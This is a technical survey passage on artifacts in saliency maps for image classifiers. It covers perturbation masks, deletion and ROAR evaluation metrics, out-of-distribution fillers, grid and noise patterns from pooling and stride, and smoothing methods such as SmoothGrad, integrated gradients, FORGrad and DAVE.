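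The objective can favor an artifact over a mask that covers the object. It adds a penalty for each deleted cell to the probability the network gives the altered picture, and the lowest total is best. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per cell, Fong and Vedaldi's default. If covering the object takes 50 cells and reduces the probability from 0.90 to 0.05, the total is 0.055. An artifact that achieves the same reduction with 5 cells has a total of 0.0505. The artifact would still have the lower total if it only reduced the probability to 0.054. Changing the penalty does not help, because when the probabilities are equal, the smaller mask has the lower total at any penalty above zero. The formula does not depend on whether the mask covers the object or whether the altered picture resembles a photograph.

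Replacing a region with constant colour or noise caused more trouble than blurring it, because colour and noise can create sharp colour contrasts that were not in the picture, while blur mostly removes detail.

### The argument from negligible probability

The swirls do make the network fail, so in one sense the mask shows something true about it. But Fong and Vedaldi judge an explanation by its predictions for images in normal use. A mask that depends on swirls explains almost nothing by that standard because, they argue, artifacts are "sampled with negligible probability when the network is operated normally".

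Taken literally, the argument that a mask is bad if it produces an improbable image would rule out good masks too. A photograph with a blurred disc or a flat grey patch exactly over the cup is also very improbable.

A good mask differs from one that exploits artifacts in that its effect carries over to other images. If blurring the cup lowers the score, then a slightly larger or shifted blur should lower it too, and we can reasonably expect a similar drop when the cup is out of focus, behind someone's hand or missing. The effect of the swirls, by contrast, may depend on their exact shape and position. Fong and Vedaldi's remedies fit this distinction because they start from the idea that an explanation, like any predictor, should generalise.

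### Making artifacts expensive

The revised objective is

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau); M))\right]$$

The last term averages the probability over small random shifts $\tau$ between the photograph and the mask. Shifts of 0 to 3 pixels in each direction give 16 positions. If an artifact reduces the probability from 0.90 to 0.05 in only one of them, the average is still about 0.85, so the artifact lowers the term only slightly. A mask that covers the object lowers the probability in nearly all positions.

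The middle term is a total-variation penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi used $\beta = 3$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.01$, so a jump from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring cells adds a penalty of 0.01, a hundred times the penalty for deleting a cell. Making the same change in four equal steps adds only $4 \times 0.01 \times 0.25^3$, or about 0.0006. Five separate cells with sharp edges have 20 such jumps and add 0.2, which outweighs the artifact's earlier advantage of 0.0045. A larger patch can fade out gradually at its edges and add only a fraction of that.

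The search sets only the mask's 28 × 28 values. The method then enlarges each value to a block of 8 × 8 pixels and blurs the result to produce $M$, so $M$ cannot contain fine lines. Fong and Vedaldi also chose blur as the standard way to delete part of an image. The search starts from a disc in the middle of the picture, and their supplementary materials explain that they softened its edge "so as not to trigger artifacts".

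They needed more than one of these measures. The marks appeared in the sky example even though its listed settings already include the total-variation penalty at the same weight of 0.01.

### Testing the masks

To check that the corrected masks did not depend on fine details, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further and applied a threshold so that every pixel was either deleted or untouched. They tested these masks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with all three kinds of deletion, although the search had only used blur. In each case, GoogLeNet's probability for the class fell quickly as the threshold rose. An artifact tuned to one kind of deletion would be unlikely to have this effect with all three. The result is less informative about whether the masks are in the right place, because a higher threshold also deletes more of the picture.

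In another experiment, Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes around the salient areas of several kinds of map and blurred the photograph inside them. The boxes drawn from their own masks were, on average, the smallest needed to reduce the normalised probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. Some advantage was to be expected, since the masks were optimised for a similar goal.

Because a mask is an edit to a picture, people can also check it by repeating the edit by hand. One mask for a picture of chocolate sauce marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring each separately confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the network's prediction, perhaps because the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

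In the last test, Fong and Vedaldi made adversarial examples by altering photographs with a gradient attack, computed masks for the clean and altered versions, and trained an AlexNet as a detector to tell the two groups apart from the masks alone. The detector was right 93.6% of the time, far more often than with other kinds of saliency map. So the remedies stop a mask from adding artifacts, but artifacts already in the picture still affect it. Applying a mask to its adversarial image also restored the network's original label as the top prediction in 40.64% of 5,000 cases. This is weak evidence that the masks work as a defence, because the detector was trained and tested on the same attack. An attacker who knew about the masks could also account for them when searching for an alteration.

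### How much of the mask comes from the smoothness setting

The masks are smooth partly because the method forces them to be. If a network recognised a fence by its thin wires, a 28 × 28 mask with a penalty on sharp edges could not show it. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method produced poor maps for very small objects and attributed this to the penalties. They had also tuned the settings to GoogLeNet, and the masks for AlexNet and VGG16 looked slightly worse. When they used the masks to draw boxes around objects, one group of settings gave an error of 46.0% and another 43.2%, though the second also minimised the scores of five classes instead of one.

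The tests with three deletions partly address this objection by showing that the marked region strongly affects the score whichever substitute is used. However, they do not show that the network uses the region as one coarse shape, because a large blurred patch also removes all the fine detail inside it.

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) made much the same criticism of the 2017 method. The class score, mask size and mask smoothness have no common unit, so weighting them differently produces different masks, and there is no clear way to say which is right. The paper's supplementary materials compare masks from both methods. The 2017 masks always mark a single connected region, even if the photograph shows several objects of the same class. Some miss the object entirely or look unnaturally speckled, so the remedies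 had not removed every artifact.

Their replacement fixes the mask's area in advance. For each of six sizes, from 5% to 80% of the picture, it looks for the mask that best preserves the class score when the rest of the picture is blurred. The reported mask is the smallest one that keeps the score at least as high as in the full photograph. The search considers only masks that change gradually enough, so it no longer has to trade a smoothness penalty against the score. Fong and colleagues say that this removes all tunable settings from the optimisation. That slightly overstates the case, because someone still has to choose how gradually the mask must change, but this choice is explicit and the same for every picture.

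In one of their examples, blurring all but about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than the whole photograph. The blur may have removed distracting content, or the blurred surroundings may themselves have raised the score. We cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Scoring maps with unnatural images

Researchers also use deletion to evaluate saliency maps produced by other methods. The deletion metric replaces pixels step by step in the map's order of importance and records the class score after each step. A faithful map should make the score fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion metric starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. Both metrics require the network to classify images that are part photograph and part filler.

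In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much the filler alone reduces accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was still in the remaining tenth of the pixels, but the original network could not use it in that form. A steep deletion curve may therefore have little to do with the evidence a saliency map highlights.

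Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains networks on images altered in the same way as the test images. For a given type of map, it replaces the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels ranked most important in every training and test image, trains five networks from scratch on the altered training images, and averages their accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy drops sharply, the pixels that the map ranked highest carried information about the class.

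An artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, shows why retraining can change how a feature ranking is judged. Hooker and colleagues ranked the uninformative features first, the worst possible order, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

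On three collections of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that blocks negative derivatives during the backward pass) did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually worse. A filter that marks edges did at least as well. Averaging the gradient over 15 noisy copies of the picture did not help, but squaring the gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave maps far better than random.

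The result for the plain gradient is weaker evidence against the 2013 saliency map than it seems. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed derivative, so those with large negative derivatives came last. The 2013 map uses absolute values, which rank pixels in the same order as squared derivatives. When Hooker and colleagues squared the derivatives, the maps did slightly better than random, which is still poor for a map that depends on the trained weights.

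### What ROAR rewards

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of retraining, which is that the pixel removal is scored on a different network from the one the map explains. If two regions carry the same information, a map may correctly mark the one that the original network used, but the new network can still learn from the other. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), a paper that uses the benchmark, adds that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a bird is replaced with grey pixels, the grey region still has the bird's shape.

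The smoothness problem also arises here. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that the 2019 masks and Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse maps from a late layer, did slightly better on ROAR than its own finer maps. The suspected reason was their smoothness, and smoothing the finer maps nearly eliminated the difference.

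Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested this systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They compared two ways of removing pixels that don't depend on the network. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the retrained network was 71.0% accurate after they removed half the pixels at random positions, and 28.2% accurate after they removed one random rectangle of the same area. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a far better explanation, although both are meaningless. Scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that look much like the missing ones, whereas a rectangle can remove a whole head or wing.

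Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps before scoring them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark, in 78 of 81. They also constructed an example with two-pixel images in which the first pixel is the label. A map that correctly marks whichever pixel the model relies on sometimes marks the wrong one for ROAR's purposes, while a processed map that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect score even though it contains no information about the model.

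ROAR measures how much information about the class a newly trained network can get from a set of pixels, and in photographs that favours large connected patches. It is therefore a poor test of whether Fong and Vedaldi's masks depend too much on smoothness.

### Why unnatural inputs are a problem at all

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, questioned the reason Hooker and colleagues gave for retraining. Hooker and colleagues had said that when an input is out of distribution, meaning that it does not come from the distribution the model trained on, one can't tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues replied that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed its prediction.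 They argued that asking what would have happened if the input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

Another reason, according to Hase and colleagues, is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. On inputs unlike any in the training data, the model's output depends heavily on things it did not learn, such as its random starting weights and the designer's choice of settings. Hase and colleagues call explanations that rely on such inputs socially misaligned, meaning that people take them to convey something they don't. Suppose a language model learns to rate the sentiment of single words, and a researcher explains its ratings by replacing each word with a blank symbol. Every explanation then depends on the model's rating of the blank, which never occurred in training.

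The swirls on the cup are a poor explanation because the network's response to them is largely an accident of training, and a user of the map wants to know what the network learned about cups. This reason supports Fong and Vedaldi's position better than the swirls' low probability does.

Hase and colleagues' solution is to add incomplete inputs to the model's own training data, so that explanations are scored on the same model they explain. They doubled each training batch by adding copies with most of the words missing. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six text datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

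This training also made high explanation scores harder to reach. One metric measures how much confidence a model loses when it receives only a few selected words. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search found selections that raised the confidence of ordinary models by 1.5 points. For models trained on incomplete texts, the best selections lowered confidence by 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a selection that drives confidence to 1 or 0 when the inputs are unfamiliar to the model. The five-cell artifact had the same advantage over the 50-cell mask. The experiments by Hase and colleagues all used text, so the effects may differ in size for photographs.

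### Filling the gap with something plausible

If the filler causes the problem, one could use realistic content instead. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) does this with a generative model that fills the removed region to match its surroundings. The resulting maps sometimes include context that an earlier masking method missed, such as the net around a fish.

A generator that fills in the masked region can add new evidence for the class. If a mask removes a boat from a harbour scene, a good generator may well fill the gap with another boat. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) steers Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, towards the network's second most likely class and checks whether the prediction changes accordingly. The metric replaces at most half of the picture, because beyond that the generator often adds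 another object.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared ways of filling in deleted pixels. With ResNet-50 and more than 15 kinds of saliency map, the deletion metric's ranking of the maps changed considerably depending on whether they used noise, a single colour, scrambled pixels or another filler. Even a linear model has this problem. If deletion sets a pixel to zero, the output changes by the weight times the pixel's value, which favours maps that multiply the gradient by the input. If deletion adds noise of the same average strength everywhere, the expected effect depends only on the weight, which favours the plain gradient.

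The insertion metric gave more stable rankings, but for a worrying reason. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each intermediate image was by its distance to the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion begins with nothing but filler, so it rewards whatever makes the image familiar to the network in the fewest steps. This is in tension with the claim in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) that starting from a blurred picture keeps the images closer to natural ones and reduces adversarial effects. Blur may well be better than a flat colour, but the early images can still be far from normal.

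None of the fillers that Picard and colleagues tested, including realistic infilling, both removed the information and kept the images ordinary. Fillers that removed more information also produced stranger images. For most fillers, the network confidently assigned a class even to a picture made of filler alone. They propose a filler optimised for each network so that the features in the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero. They report that this filler balances the two goals better than the others but does not fully achieve both.

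### Masks that optimise the score

Newer methods search directly for masks that do well on these metrics. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a picture into 64 patches and looks for the few that best preserve the model's answer when the rest are hidden. The search needs no gradients. It samples many combinations, keeps the best and samples more like them. In one example it raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. The method also works on models that answer questions about pictures. When such a model wrongly answered that an object was present, a single mask corrected the answer in 94.44% of test cases for one model and 96.00% for another.

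A mask of 64 patches is too coarse to draw swirls along a rim, so the division into patches partly serves the same purpose as Fong and Vedaldi's penalties. But Gu and colleagues use the model's response to masked pictures both to optimise the masks and to grade the result. A combination of patches that happens to trigger an odd response would improve both the optimisation score and the grade. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks with blur and also tested them with noise and flat colour, a check that would help to rule this out. The corrected answers are useful evidence that the masks can change what the model does, but weaker evidence of what it relied on in the unmasked picture.

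*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also looks for regions that are sufficient for a prediction, in vision transformers. If a photograph shows several objects of the same class, the mask may mark only one, because one is enough for the prediction, whereas a sensitivity map highlights them all. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes its noise separately for each picture to keep the masked picture as close as possible to familiar input. Its masks had better overall insertion and deletion scores than maps made by covering one square at a time, though those maps gave steeper curves at the start.

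A mask that marks one of three birds can be right about what is sufficient for the prediction but wrong about what the score is sensitive to. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such conflicts can arise between any two of three common measures of faithfulness: how well a map predicts the effect of small changes, whether the selected features are enough for the prediction, and whether removing them destroys it. For each pair of measures, there are cases in which they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies which comparisons count, and that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice. If the purpose is to learn how a network classifies ordinary photographs, it favours comparisons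 with images the network could plausibly receive, which the available fillers only approximate.

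## Grid patterns and noise that pooling and stride put into gradients

The swirls on Fong and Vedaldi's cup appeared because a search had altered the photograph. The saliency map of an unaltered photograph can also contain artifacts, because the layers that shrink the image inside a convolutional network pass derivatives back unevenly. These layers include max-pooling and convolutions with a stride of 2, whose filters move two positions at a time and produce an output half as wide and high as the input. Both can leave fine patterns in the gradient that are unrelated to the object in the picture.

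### Two small examples

Max-pooling the row [3, 5, 2, 4] in pairs gives 5 and 4. Raising the 3 slightly doesn't change the sum of these outputs, because the 5 next to it is still larger. The gradient of the sum is therefore [0, 1, 0, 1]. Average pooling gives 4 and 3, and every input affects the sum equally, so the gradient is 0.5 everywhere. With max-pooling, the positions of the ones depend on the input. For example, the gradient for [5, 3, 2, 4] is [1, 0, 0, 1]. In a real picture, the gradient therefore looks more like noise than a regular grid.

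A stride produces a regular grid in the gradient. For example, a filter that adds up three neighbouring values and moves two positions at a time along a row of seven covers inputs 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so it counts the third and fifth inputs twice. The gradient of the sum of the three results is [1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1], whatever the seven values are. In two dimensions, the counts for rows and columns multiply, so the filter covers some pixels four times and others twice or once, which gives a checkerboard.

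Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the checkerboards in computer-generated pictures to uneven overlap in transposed convolutions. Networks that generate images often use this operation to enlarge a small array. It turns each value into a small square of the larger picture, and the squares overlap unevenly when the filter's width is not a multiple of its stride. The backward pass through an ordinary convolution is also a transposed convolution, so it can put the same pattern into a gradient.

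Training could in principle remove the grid. A filter with weights (1, 2, 1) gives the gradient [1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1], which is even apart from the ends. This requires the outer weights to add up to the middle one, and such conditions restrict the filters a network can learn. Odena and colleagues report that it is hard for networks to avoid the pattern completely. Choosing a filter width that is a multiple of the stride helps but doesn't guarantee an even gradient. With a stride of 2, a filter with weights (1, 2, 3, 1) covers every input away from the ends twice, yet the gradient there alternates between 4 and 3.

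Odena and colleagues' evidence on gradients comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make pictures by following the gradient of a second network that classifies pictures as real or generated. The generator's pictures had strong two-pixel patterns when the second network's first layer had a stride of 2, and very mild ones when that layer was an ordinary convolution. Odena and colleagues also saw less regular noise in gradients, which they attributed to max-pooling.

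The gradient still measures sensitivity correctly, but the zeros in the first example don't mean that those parts of the picture are unimportant, because 3 and 5 may belong to the same patch of fur.

### Shattered gradients

Depth can also make the gradient change erratically between nearby inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with random weights, a single input, a single output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, then computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

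The derivative is a sum over all paths through the network. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active, and nothing otherwise. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Over $L$ layers, a share of $(1/2)^L$ of the paths is then active for one input and a share of $(1/4)^L$ for both. The correlation between the two derivatives is the ratio of these shares:

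$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Derivatives pass back through this shortcut unchanged, whatever the input. In each layer, the shortcut and the ordinary route contribute equally to the size of the derivative. Two inputs share all of the shortcut's contribution but only half of the ordinary route's, so the correlation between their derivatives falls to 3/4 of its value with each layer and is $(3/4)^L$ after $L$ layers. After ten layers it is 0.056, compared with 0.001 without skip connections.

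The decline is much slower in ResNets that also use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread. The correlation then falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales each layer's contribution. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 when $\beta = 1$. Their tests of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs fitted the theory. At 50 layers, the gradients for different photographs no longer shared a common structure in the network without skip connections, but still did in the network with them.

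Shattering is less closely connected to noisy saliency maps than its name suggests, although researchers often cite it to explain them. The theory describes networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The correlation is also between derivatives at two different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels of one map. Two nearly identical photographs activate mostly the same neurons, so their gradients should be more alike than the formula predicts. The theory is still a reason to doubt that one photograph's map will hold for a slightly different photograph.

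### Where the fine patterns enter

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, looked for the layers responsible in full-sized classifiers. They used the Fourier transform, which splits a map into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad patches, and the highest frequencies describe values that alternate from pixel to pixel, like [0, 1, 0, 1]. They averaged the spectra over 1,000 images for ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50, and found more high-frequency content in gradient-based maps than in maps from methods that cover or disturb parts of the picture and record the score. The paper reports consistent results for ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network, and for a vision transformer (ViT).

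They then followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet50, from the class score to the pixels. The high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step and stayed fairly level in between. An untrained ResNet50 showed the same trend, which suggests that it comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network had learned. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high-frequency content. In a trained VGG16, the ordinary convolutions smoothed the gradient, and each max-pooling layer roughened it again. Max-pooling added less high-frequency content with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, and increasing the stride to 4 made little further difference.

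The jumps alone are weak evidence, because the gradient grows in width and height at each of these steps, and Muzellec and colleagues caution that their measure can't be compared across sizes. Comparing max-pooling with average pooling at the same step avoids this problem and better supports their account.

### Averaging over noisy copies

A user who wants a cleaner map can average the gradient over several similar pictures. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a photograph in tiny steps towards a copy with very faint random noise. The two looked the same to a person, and the network classified every picture in between correctly. Even so, the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply along the way. They suspected that much of the noise in saliency maps comes from such local fluctuations, and proposed the average

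$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $M_c$ is the gradient of the class score and each $\epsilon_j$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. The maps looked best to them when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and changed little beyond 50 samples.

SmoothGrad can reduce patterns that vary with the input but not a fixed grid, as the two small examples show. If noise with a standard deviation of 2 is added to every value of [3, 5, 2, 4], the smaller number in each pair exceeds the larger about 24% of the time. The average gradient is then [0.24, 0.76, 0.24, 0.76], which is closer to the even result of average pooling. The gradient of the strided filter is [1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1] for every noisy copy, so averaging does not change it.

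Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain the effect in terms of how quickly the score fluctuates as a pixel's value changes. (These frequencies differ from the spatial ones that Muzellec and colleagues measured.) Differentiation amplifies fast fluctuations. The function $\sin x + 0.01 \sin 200x$ looks like a plain sine wave with a barely visible ripple, but its derivative is

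$$\cos x + 2\cos 200x$$

so the ripple has twice the influence of the main wave. Averaging over noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ multiplies the second term by $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, and leaves the first almost untouched.

Adding more noise also removes slower fluctuations, but SmoothGrad itself has no rule for how much to add. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a version of SmoothGrad with squared gradients can produce contradictory maps at different noise levels. They suggest either using a rule to choose the level or combining maps from many levels.

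The average in the formula approximates the gradient of a different function, the class score averaged over noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad therefore describes how the network responds around grainy pictures. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, noise of 10% to 20% has a standard deviation of about 26 to 51. Noise this strong is plainly visible, and random noise lies almost entirely off the image manifold. Some samples are not valid images because their pixel values are out of range. For instance, a black pixel falls below zero in half of the samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples, and puts its proportion as high as 12.62%.

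Smilkov and colleagues found that training a network on noisy pictures also made its maps clearer, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the clearest maps. Noisy pictures are normal inputs for a network trained this way, but it is a different network from the one a user may want to explain.

According to *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, input noise shifts the features of a convolutional network's map to other positions, because it changes which ReLUs are active and which positions max-pooling selects. The change from [0, 1, 0, 1] to [1, 0, 0, 1] is one such shift. Averaging shifted copies of the map pixel by pixel smears a sharp feature across several pixels, and the resulting smooth patch may be broader than the region the network responded to in any single copy.

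Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye for a random sample of 200 pictures. They found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient and integrated gradients, with the greatest improvement for objects on a uniform background. They left open whether the scattered pixels in the original maps reflect how the network classifies pictures.

### Averaging along a path from black

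Integrated gradients averages over a different set of pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues define the value for input $i$ as

$$A_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\right|_{z \,=\, (1-t)\,r + t\,x} dt$$

where $F$ is the network's output for the class, $r$ is the reference and $z$ is the picture a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line from $r$ to $x$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. The values for all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(r)$. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred a straight line because it is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs with equal values the same credit.

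Dimming [3, 5, 2, 4] towards a black reference never changes which value in a pair is larger, so the gradient is [0, 1, 0, 1] at every step and integrated gradients returns [0, 5, 0, 4]. These values correctly add up to 9 but still show the pattern from max-pooling. In later layers, where the network has added constants to the values, dimming can change which neurons are active, so averaging the gradients has more effect.

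A photograph at half brightness could have come from a camera, so this part of the path is closer to natural images than SmoothGrad's grainy copies are. The nearly black pictures are less natural. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar concern about a rival method that mixes pixels from the photograph and the reference, speculating that some mixtures are so unlike the training data that they could cause artifacts.

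The alternatives Sarpong and Commey list include a path through blurred copies of the picture and one defined by a generative model. A good generative model could keep the whole path near natural images, but the map would then depend on that model as well as the classifier.

### Filtering the gradient

FORGrad, a method by Muzellec and colleagues, takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, deletes everything above a cut-off frequency, and transforms the rest back before computing the map. For example, deleting the alternation from [0, 1, 0, 1] leaves 0.5 everywhere, which is the gradient of average pooling.

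Muzellec and colleagues tested whether removing the gradient's high frequencies discards useful information. They used the gradient in a first-order Taylor expansion to predict how the network's output changes when the image changes by a small amount $\epsilon$. The filtered gradient predicted the output almost as well as the full one, even when only the lowest frequencies remained. Replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled gradients or random noise gave much larger errors. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

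That claim is stronger than the test supports, because the result depends on which changes $\epsilon$ one tries. If all four values in the row rise by 0.1, the full and the filtered gradient both correctly predict a rise of 0.2. If the values change by −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, the sum again rises by 0.2, but the filtered gradient predicts no change. An adversarial attack can exploit such alternating changes, and some researchers regard sensitivity to high frequencies as real behaviour of the network. The filter is easier to defend if one only cares about changes that are smooth across neighbouring pixels.

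For each combination of network and type of map, Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, then measured the score on 1,280 others. The score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so it too relies on partly deleted pictures.

| Map | ResNet50V2 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
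| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| Squared gradients, averaged over noise | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

On ResNet50V2, filtering brought SmoothGrad's score close to the 0.41 of RISE, a method that covers random parts of the picture. Filtered SmoothGrad took 48 seconds for 100 pictures, compared with 626 for RISE. Filtering brought mostly small gains on the vision transformer and made integrated gradients worse on ConvNeXt.

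The cut-off was chosen because it scored best on this metric, so computing the final scores on separate photographs guards against a lucky choice of cut-off but not against a flaw in the metric. When Muzellec and colleagues filled the deleted areas with random noise instead of zeros, the plain gradient still gained 0.11, but SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03.

They also checked whether smoothness alone raises a map's score. It did not, since a smooth blob in a random place scored −0.018 and the same pixels scattered at random scored 0.041. But a random blob is usually in the wrong place, and it would be more relevant to compare a partly correct map with a smoother version of it. In another experiment, they filtered the finished maps instead of the gradients. The plain gradient map scored 0.28, the same as with FORGrad, so its improvement may come more from smoothing than from repairing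 the gradient. SmoothGrad scored 0.32 this way, compared with 0.37 when they filtered the gradients first, which suggests that FORGrad does contribute something to SmoothGrad.

A second metric hardly changed. It measures the correlation between the map's values for random sets of pixels and the drop in the score when those pixels are deleted. For the plain gradient, it went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the metric's bias towards fine detail, since scattered random pixels scored 0.31 and random blobs only 0.14.

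The best cut-off can be very low. In one example it was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unchanged. Such a filter removes far more than a two-pixel grid. It may also remove coarser grids, which successive pooling layers can produce, but it hides any fine detail that the network uses, much as Fong and Vedaldi's smooth masks do. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) objects that FORGrad uses the same cut-off for every picture and can only suppress high frequencies.

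FORGrad adjusts one number to raise its score. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a separate network to produce maps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. This is consistent if one accepts the metric as the definition of a good map, a condition they half-jokingly acknowledge in their title, but it is circular in the same way as Gu and colleagues' masks. Møller and colleagues also report good results on other measures, including how stable the maps are.

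### Patches in vision transformers

Muzellec and colleagues suggest that their filter does less for the vision transformer because that network has no max-pooling or stride, but ViT-B/16 does have an equivalent of a stride. It cuts the picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies each by the same weights, as a convolution with a width and stride of 16 would. The squares do not overlap, so no pixel counts twice, but the last step of the backward pass handles each square separately. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares maps from ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 that link a classification to particular training images, and finds a visible patch structure in the ViT-B/16 maps.

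*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes fine texture in the gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that relates patches within local windows. The texture appears to line up with the windows, but this is an impression not backed by measurements. Grad-CAM maps of the same network show large square blocks because the method enlarges a 7 × 7 grid to 224 × 224 pixels.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, try to remove such patterns in two steps. A transformer multiplies its inputs by weights that themselves depend on the input. A minimal example is $f(x) = x \cdot x$, where the first $x$ is the weight. At $x = 3$ the output is 9 and the derivative is 6, of which 3 comes from the change in the input and 3 from the change in the weight. DAVE drops the second part, which can fluctuate strongly. Multiplying the remaining 3 by the input gives the output, 9, while multiplying the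 full derivative by the input would give 18.

The fixed grid remains after this step, so Wróbel and colleagues also compute maps for slightly shifted and rotated copies of the picture, then move each map back into place before averaging. This lines up the object across the maps but not the grid. In the strided example, a shift by one position turns the alternating 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 1, and the average is an even 1.5. Odena and colleagues had noticed that shifting the picture at each step also cancelled some of the checkerboard in DeepDream, a program that exaggerates patterns in a picture by following a network's gradient.

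A photograph shifted by a few pixels is still an ordinary photograph, so shifted copies are more natural to average over than grainy or nearly black ones, although DAVE also adds some noise. Wróbel and colleagues report that its maps are more stable and more precise than those of earlier methods. However, because DAVE drops part of the derivative, its maps no longer measure how the score would respond to a small change in the pixels.

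## Sharp maps that barely depend on the trained network

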